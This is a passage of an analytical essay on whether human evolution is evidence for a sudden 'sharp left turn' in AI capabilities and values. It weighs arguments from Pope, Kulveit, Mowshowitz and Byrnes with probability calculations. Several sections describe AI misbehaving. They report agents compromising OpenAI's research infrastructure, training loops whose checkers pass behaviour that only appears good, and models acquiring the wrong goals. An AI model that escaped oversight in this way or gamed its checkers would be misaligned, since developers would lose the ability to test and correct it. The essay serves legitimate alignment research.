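Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals already had many ways besides genes to influence the next generation. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers pass on hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit says these make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and thinks they could let monkeys pass on a lot of learned behaviour. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, and animals already had the means, it is odd that they got almost none of the benefit.

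Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a new kind of search in which ideas can spread from brain to brain and useful variants can spread further than others. For this to continue, each person who holds an idea must pass it on to at least one other person on average. If 100 people know a technique and each person who knows it teaches an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, about 35 people will know it after ten generations, compared with about 259 if the average is 1.1. A small improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether ideas die out or keep spreading and changing, even if brains barely change. Cultural evolution could then lead to discoveries such as fire, symbolic language and trade, each of which made further discoveries easier.

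One reader replied that most of Kulveit's channels are far weaker than speech. Young beavers get shelter from their parents' dam but don't learn from it how to build a better one, and a mirror neuron may help an animal copy an action without learning why it works. The reader proposed a small repair to Pope's argument, replacing the claim that animals lose everything earlier generations learned with the claim that they fail to improve on it. This fits the evidence on animal traditions better, but it means that showing AI training preserves knowledge is no longer enough to support the argument about AI. One would also have to know whether AI systems can already build on their own discoveries without people, or whether that change is still to come.

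Kulveit doesn't claim to know what caused the human jump. He concludes that we can't use the human case to rule out a sudden jump in AI, but he is also sceptical of people who use it to predict one.

### Where AI might have a similar waste

Pope looked for wasted learning in training, but learning may also be wasted when a model is used. When someone spends an afternoon explaining a company's software to an AI model, the model can use the explanation for the rest of the conversation, but the numbers in its network do not change. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, what the model learned vanishes when the conversation ends. Kulveit made the same point about GPT-4 in 2023. Many copies of a model work at the same time, so together they meet far more problems than any person does, and they may solve the same one thousands of times.

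This seems closer to Pope's picture of animals before culture than anything in training does. The amount of useful knowledge the copies lose is hard to estimate. Much of what they work out is already in their training data, and developers can recover some of the rest by training the next model on records of earlier work. But Pope's estimate of what earlier training runs could add doesn't account for this loss.

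*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, addresses Pope's claim that to repeat the human jump in the same way, developers would have to give the inner learner billions of times as much optimizing power as the outer process. Mowshowitz asks "Why billions?" and suggests that a similar jump might only require an inner learner that is better than the outer process at the things that matter.

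Mowshowitz also thinks AI could find its own equivalents of culture. Pope had suggested that AI might still advance very quickly if AIs did AI research or sought out new training data. Mowshowitz compares AIs doing AI research to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs seeking out data to people preparing lessons for their children. If an AI could do a human researcher's job, many fast copies of it could work in parallel. Even if AI took over the work gradually, Mowshowitz expects the whole change to take a few years at most, whereas industrial civilisation took centuries and farming took millennia.

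Pope answered that fast progress alone is not a sharp left turn, because a sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail as abilities generalize. He is right, so claims about the speed of progress and claims about the reliability of an AI's values need separate evidence.

### Byrnes's three requirements

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires three things:

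- **Generation:** something has to produce new ideas and pass them on.
- **Selection:** something has to keep the good ideas and drop the bad ones.
- **Accumulation:** new ideas have to build on the ones that survived, with no fixed limit.

Science meets all three requirements, and so does natural selection, with mutations in place of ideas. Byrnes thinks Pope's argument covers only generation. Like people, language models take in and pass on ideas very quickly, but without selection they could fill the world with nonsense.

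Selection can rely on outside evidence or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. AlphaZero needed no discernment to improve at chess, because the rules determine who has won. Mathematicians can similarly use a program called Lean to check every step of a formal proof, but people built most of mathematics without such programs. Byrnes imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them any new data. Discernment matters even more in business or military strategy, where no program can determine who is right.

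In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three abilities to any significant degree. They could often tell that an idea was wrong, but the correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers trained them again. People who spot a mistake can stop believing it and drop it from the next edition of a textbook. Byrnes allowed that unreleased models might already be changing this.

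### How much had changed by late 2026

AI systems now generate important new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) found it in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of continuous work.

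The work also involved selection. OpenAI published a version of the proof that Lean can check, so verifying the result did not depend on the agents' judgement. But Lean can't determine whether a valid step is useful. Agents that couldn't tell a promising approach from a hopeless one would be unlikely to solve a problem like this in 88 hours, however many of them there were.

A large team of AI agents resembles the pool of learners in Henrich's model of culture, except that Henrich's learners each make a somewhat different attempt. Ten thousand copies of one model may make many of the same mistakes, so they could be much less useful than 10,000 different people unless developers find ways to make them try different things.

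Accumulation is harder to assess. Many agents now keep written notes between sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use such notes more successfully, though one model, Kimi K2.5, tended to treat its notes as important even when they were irrelevant to the task. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that AI would learn to keep learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

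Byrnes doubts that a language model can build on new ideas just by writing itself notes. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. A person could learn the subject in a few months because studying changes the brain. The model's network would stay the same, so it would have to make sense of matrices and eigenvectors again each time it produced a word. Byrnes predicts that it could not extend the subject, even with its own notes.

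Another participant replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that later steps could start from earlier conclusions. Someone else pointed to work by the company Sakana, which trained a network to turn a document almost instantly into a small change to a language model's weights. Byrnes did not consider this the kind of continual learning he meant. Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the linear algebra experiment. The fluid-motion proof doesn't settle the question either, because the agents may have relied mainly on concepts already in their training data.

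Knowledge can also accumulate more slowly, without notes. When AI produces a correct proof, people can publish it, and developers can train the next model on it. Knowledge then builds up from one model to the next, much as it does between human generations, although a new model may arrive within months. Byrnes's judgement about released models is therefore out of date in mathematics, at least if we count the people who choose the problems and train the models as part of the system. It may still be right about AI working alone in fields where answers are harder to check.

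Public records of discoveries show the same unevenness. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the rate of discovery in several fields before and after January 2026. Reported security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI had found at least 18 of them. Progress in mathematics also seemed to speed up, though it is harder to measure. Seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including one for training a small language model quickly, showed no clear acceleration. These counts stop before the fluid-motion proof, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

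### AI doing AI research

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Estimated success rates were 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

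The remaining human work limits how much faster research can go. Suppose AI does a share p of the work instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed and neither can start until the other has finished. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

If p is 46 percent, the factor is 1.9, but OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on tasks of one length, so the true value of p may be quite different. The factor is 10 if p is 90 percent, and 100 if p is 99 percent. It would reach Pope's 100,000 only if people did no more than one part in 100,000 of the work. Progress can therefore seem modest for a long time and then speed up sharply as the last human tasks disappear. Even then, computing power and the time experiments take would limit it.

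AI research by AIs is only partly like cultural accumulation. Code and published results build up outside any one model, as human knowledge does in books. But AI research also produces better learners, whereas human culture produced rockets without redesigning the brain. Byrnes compares this to early humans deliberately breeding more intelligent descendants, which never happened. Pope also sees little resemblance to the human case, and infers that we can learn little about this route from evolution. The difference isn't necessarily reassuring, because humans never had a feedback loop in which better learners design even better ones.

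Pope is nevertheless fairly optimistic that existing ways of shaping an AI's values would keep working. His essay lists eight of these methods, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent technical advances, such as more efficient use of training data. He expects no serious conflict in any of the 88 combinations, though some would need adjustment, and suggests testing pairs at random. The main exception is methods that depend on the internal structure of a particular type of network. Mowshowitz objects that all this evidence comes from models of similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. Testing combinations is still a good idea, but it can't show in advance whether the methods will work on those models.

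Methods that work can also be too slow. If a company produces a new model every six months and needs two months to test each model's values, it gets the results before the next model is ready. If AI cuts the time between models to one month and testing still takes two, the company will have two newer models by the time the results arrive. AI might speed up the testing too, but people would then have to trust the AI that did it.

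Developers can also stop and wait, as OpenAI did in 2026. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. The company could evidently slow one line of research, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

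### AI gathering its own data

Pope's other route is closer to what happened with human culture. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run experiments, learn from the results and use that knowledge to plan more. Pope expects the need for new data to limit this, because researchers can learn only so much from theory without experiments. Byrnes thinks this underrates discernment. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, and the data that would answer a question often already exist in papers nobody has analysed well. The number of experiments an AI had run would therefore be a poor measure of how far it had moved beyond human knowledge.

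Pope has described how such a loop could work. A model produces many answers, a checker keeps the best, and developers train the next model on those. This works for as long as the checker's scores match real quality. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are right, 89 percent are wrong in ways the checker catches, and 1 percent are wrong in ways that always fool it. Among the answers that pass, the share that fool the checker is

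1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9 percent

If the next model produces answers in the same proportions as those that passed, 91 percent of its answers will be right, up from 10 percent. But the share of undetected errors will also have grown, from 1 percent to 9 percent, and repeating the process with the same checker won't remove them.

The same can happen to values. A checker that tests for good behaviour will also pass behaviour that only appears good. If the checker tests only whether an experiment succeeded, nothing in the loop tests values. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker lets developers run many rounds with little risk of false results, but it doesn't show them what values the model has.

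An AI that learns while people are using it would be even harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a model that stays the same. By July, an agent that passed its tests in January might be using six months of notes it was never tested with. Developers can at least read and delete notes. Changes to a network's weights are much harder to interpret, and a company could copy them to every agent at once, while human customs usually take years to spread. The company could test each updated model before releasing it, but the AI would then learn more slowly.

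## How much a single case can support

Human evolution happened once, and people on every side of the debate about AI argue from it. Yudkowsky sees a warning in it, Cannell sees a reason for optimism, and Pope thinks it should play no part in forecasts of AI. They disagree both about what happened and about how much we can learn from one example.

### What writers use the human case for

One case is enough to show that something is possible. Many people understand natural selection and still don't want to spread their genes, so a learner can understand what shaped it without adopting the same goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the human case mainly to show what is possible. Kulveit uses it in a similarly modest way, declining to rule out a sudden jump in AI.

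Estimating how often something happens takes much more evidence than a single case. Yudkowsky comes close to such an estimate in *AGI Ruin*, where he expects training to go wrong in much the same way as evolution did. Cannell and Sotala also use the human case as evidence of what to expect, but they count it as a success or a partial success.

Other writers use humans to illustrate a mechanism that they defend on separate grounds. Soares's argument that minds converge on competence but not on their makers' goals does not depend on human evolution, although Soares also cites humans as a precedent. Byrnes's story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans, is almost purely an illustration.

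A criticism of the human case can therefore weaken one argument that uses it without weakening another. If gradient descent turns out to be very unlike natural selection, Yudkowsky's expectation loses support, but Soares's argument about competence does not. By the same reasoning, an example that only illustrates an argument shouldn't make anyone more confident in its conclusion. CoinRun already shows that training can produce the wrong goal, so the main dispute is now about how often this will happen and how serious it will be.

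### What makes an analogy strong

An analogy can rest on many similarities and still be weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are a poor guide to whether a planet has life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a better test from the philosopher Paul Bartha. In the known case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the feature being predicted. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference between the cases that would break it. The connection is often causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation.

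Natural selection shaped human motives by acting on behaviour. A drive could spread if it led to behaviour that promoted fitness in ancestral conditions, even if it would not do so later. This explanation doesn't depend on DNA or sexual reproduction. AI training also rewards behaviour, so it could produce drives that lead to the rewarded behaviour during training but not afterwards. The most important differences between evolution and AI training are those that might prevent this, such as developers' ability to test and retrain a model, or the human concepts a model learns before developers shape its motives.

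The sudden growth of human capabilities had a different cause, which probably involved knowledge building up across generations. If Pope is right that AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning, the analogy fails for capabilities, but that would not undermine it for motives. One can reasonably accept either comparison and reject the other.

Even a good analogy may establish only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suspected that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, and he called for an experiment to test the idea.

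### What one case does to a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting the next trial when nothing is known except the results so far. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it will occur next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose we count humans as one trial, in which selection produced an intelligent species with goals other than fitness. Then s and n are both 1, and the rule gives 2/3.

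This figure rests on very little data. Before the first trial, the rule treats every possible frequency between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, which has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Only one of the three results behind the 2/3 is real. After that one result, the probability that the true frequency is below x is x², so there is still a one in four chance that the outcome happens less than half the time. A range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true frequency runs from

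√0.025 ≈ 16 percent to √0.975 ≈ 99 percent

A single contrary case would bring the prediction back to 1/2.

The answer also depends on what counts as the outcome. Cannell regards humans as a case of successful alignment because there are so many of them. If we count humans that way, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next intelligent species will also be a success. We can't use the rule to decide which description is more relevant to AI.

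The rule also doesn't account for how similar the trials are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that one careful experiment can sometimes justify a general conclusion, for instance about a chemical compound with a stable nature. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample can be far more than 2/3 confident about the next. We know much less about what different minds have in common.

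Bayes' theorem allows a more informative calculation, because it asks how strongly each hypothesis would have led us to expect the human case. Let H be the hypothesis that agents shaped by selection or training generally acquire goals other than the one they were selected for. Suppose we start with even odds on H. If H is true, the human outcome had a probability of 0.9, and if H is false, it had a probability of 0.5. The probability of H is now

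(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

or 64 percent. If causes found only in evolution would have made the human outcome just as likely without any general tendency, the second probability is also 0.9, and H stays at 50 percent. The table shows how much depends on that second number. All the probabilities are invented.

| Probability of the human outcome if H is true | Probability if H is false | Belief in H afterwards |
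|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The calculation is correct only if the starting 50 percent leaves out the human case. Everyone in this debate already knew that people use contraception, and that knowledge may have influenced their starting estimate about AI. If it did, raising the estimate from 50 to 64 percent counts the same evidence twice. Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence.

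### Whether a known cause makes the case irrelevant

Pope argues that if we understand what caused the sharp left turn in human history, and AI development lacks that cause, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration. He imagines a car maker called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes exploded. An investigation finds that the company used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they shouldn't infer that cars in general tend to explode.

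This corresponds to the last row of the table. A car with landmines for hubcaps is likely to explode whether or not cars in general are dangerous, so its explosion is almost no evidence about other cars. Pope applies similar reasoning to motives, objecting that ancient and modern people are separate training runs.

The rule is valid if both of its conditions are certain. Suppose instead that someone is 70 percent confident that causes specific to evolution made the human outcome likely, and thinks the second probability is otherwise 0.5. It is then

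0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

and belief in H rises to 54 percent. The human case has lost most of its force, but not all of it. Full confidence would be hard to justify for capabilities, because Pope's account leaves the start of cultural accumulation unexplained.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, since we often understand what caused a past event and rarely find exactly the same cause in the new case. He also disputes the car example, arguing that if a company that had dominated the market and built the world's best cars turned out to be using landmines as hubcaps, people would have good reason to trust other car makers less.

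Mowshowitz then imagines a different history, in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He thinks it would be crazy not to find that history reassuring about AI. If it would have been evidence against a sharp left turn, the actual history must be evidence for one.

This is correct as a matter of probability, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. If the actual outcome has a probability of 0.9 when H is true and 0.5 when H is false, observing it raises belief in H from 50 to 64 percent, and the opposite outcome would have lowered it to 17 percent. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the opposite outcome would also have lowered it to 17 percent, but the actual one raises it only to 51 percent. The thought experiment therefore shows that the human case is evidence, but not that it is strong evidence.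 Pope considers the alternative history close to impossible, as someone who accepted the second pair of probabilities would.

Pope replied that precedents should be judged by their causal structure, not by how similar they look. He noted that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, as with the pattern of dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Human evolution and AI development share some causes, but the same cause can have different effects in each. For example, a stronger learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. In AI, this implies that more computing power will keep bringing improvements, while in human history it led to a sudden jump once culture stopped so much learning from being lost.

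His point about causes is consistent with Bartha's test, and Mowshowitz accepted part of it. Mowshowitz wrote that if evolution was bound to produce a sharp left turn, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable instead of citing the result. But he doesn't think it was inevitable, and he suspects that few people would find the mechanisms obvious if they didn't already know how human history turned out. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the second column of the table.

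Pope wrote his ban on illustrations for the speed of AI progress, and it is harder to defend when extended to other topics. Illustrating AI development with a process that AI doesn't have would be misleading. But ice cream can still illustrate how a learner comes to pursue a proxy, because CoinRun shows that this also happens in training.

### What observers are bound to see

The human case may also be a biased sample, because only an intelligent species can study its own history. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined this problem for a different evolutionary argument, that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because a blind process produced human intelligence.

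Shulman and Bostrom's "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" compares a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilisation that looks back will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so that finding alone doesn't seem to help anyone work out which universe they are in.

Whether this is right depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Your chance of being in those rooms is 100 percent after heads and 1 percent after tails, so the probability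 of heads is 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the universe in which intelligence evolves easily, because that universe contains far more observers. Some people distrust the assumption because it supports such a sweeping conclusion with hardly any observation. The self-sampling assumption requires evidence that didn't have to exist for humans to be here, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved complex learning and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent along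 separate lines. Humans could have evolved without any of these animals, so their abilities suggest that evolving fairly clever brains from simple nervous systems isn't extraordinarily hard.

If intelligence required several extremely unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would usually be spread across the planet's habitable period. Two of them would therefore be unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but "do not cripple" it. However, neurons evolved only once, before all these lineages separated, so we can't use the comparison with octopuses to judge how lucky that step was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats their analysis to show forecasters that even widely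 cited arguments need this kind of check.

The same bias affects Cannell's claim that human evolution was a success, because only a surviving species could make that claim. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* acknowledges this, so it relies on the absence of ruins from earlier civilisations. Humans could have evolved on a planet with such ruins, so finding none is some evidence that intelligent species don't usually die out.

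How much evidence depends on how likely an earlier civilisation was in the first place. Suppose that one had a probability of 0.5 of arising, and that intelligent species die out either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. Finding no ruins then has a probability of

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 or 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

and someone who began with even odds should become 63 percent confident in the lower extinction rate. If an earlier civilisation had only a 1 percent chance of arising, the two probabilities are 0.991 and 0.999, and confidence barely moves from 50 percent. Nothing in the fossil record suggests that another species came close before humans and their relatives, so the lower figure seems nearer the truth.

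### Other species and bred animals

Other species provide plenty of evidence that selection produces drives for food, safety and mates, and that these drives can misfire, as they did in jewel beetles. But only humans have built a technological civilisation, so we still have just one case to support the claim that capabilities can advance much faster than motives change.

Related species are also not independent trials. Wolves and deer both get hungry largely because they inherited hunger from the same ancestors. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases n similar ones are worth with the formula

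n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand species are worth about two independent cases. (The correlation is invented.) An octopus adds more than another mammal would, because it shares so little of our history, but natural selection shaped it too.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his response to *AGI Ruin*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers to compare AI training to selective breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders choose traits deliberately. He thinks that if people had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely show both traits across the range of situations humans now face.

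The best-known test of breeding for temperament began in the Soviet Union in 1959, under the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, researchers started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms and bred only those that reacted to a person in a friendly way, such as by wagging their tails. Only about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females had young in each generation. Most of the original foxes had been fearful or aggressive toward people, but *Human Social Evolution* reports that after several generations, their descendants sought contact.

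The foxes are good evidence that strong, consistent selection can produce the temperament a breeder wants. Farmers had already bred the starting population in captivity for about 50 years, and *Fear and Foxes* traces some of its ancestry to Canadian foxes that could reproduce on farms. This may have made the change easier. But *The domestication of the larynx* describes a successful repetition with wild-caught rats, so earlier farming can't be the whole explanation.

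The experiment also produced changes nobody had selected for. Within six generations, some foxes had floppy ears, curly tails and white spots. These changes were harmless, but they show that selecting for one trait can alter others. Researchers disagree about whether domesticated animals in general share a single set of such changes.

Breeding seems to adjust existing drives more than it creates new ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment on red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Birds selected for less fear of humans became calmer and more sociable, but they still wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before. Foxes already had social behaviour that breeders could redirect toward people. An AI's only similar starting point may be the patterns of friendly behaviour it has learned from human writing.

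The breeding experiments don't test what happens when an animal becomes much more capable. Domestication has changed animals' mental abilities only slightly, and a tame fox can't invent a way to escape its keepers' control. The researchers also selected for friendly behaviour, which could come from affection, reduced fear or an expectation of food. The motive makes little difference on a farm, but it might matter a great deal in an animal that could get food without people.

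### Human lives as a larger sample

If training is more like a lifetime than like evolution, there are billions of examples to learn from. People grow up, become rich, move to other countries and gain power, and we can observe whether their values last. The American women who had fewer children after the pill arrived are among these examples.

Pope accepts evidence of this kind because he thinks some of the same causes play similar roles in brains and artificial networks. For example, he argues that people learn from far less text than was used to train GPT-4, so learning methods that need much less data must exist. Mowshowitz complains that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as grounds for optimism when he could easily list as many differences. Both would do better to hold reassuring and alarming comparisons to the same standard.

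Human lives are also far from independent, because all people have much the same innate drives and nearly all grow up among other people. Judged against the much wider range of minds that training might produce, their outcomes would be highly correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, even eight billion lives would provide only about as much evidence as two independent cases. We can learn a great deal from them about how human values respond to circumstances, but much less about a mind without human drives.

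No person has ever become vastly more capable than everyone else combined. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. When a powerful person continues to behave well, it can be hard to tell whether this is because their values have lasted or because other people could still stop them.

Researchers can enlarge the sample more directly by training AI systems. Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different environment, but Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in a small share of CoinRun's levels and train new agents to see what changed. Such experiments can separate causes that occurred together in human history. But they share one limitation with human lives, because researchers can run them safely only on systems they can still control.
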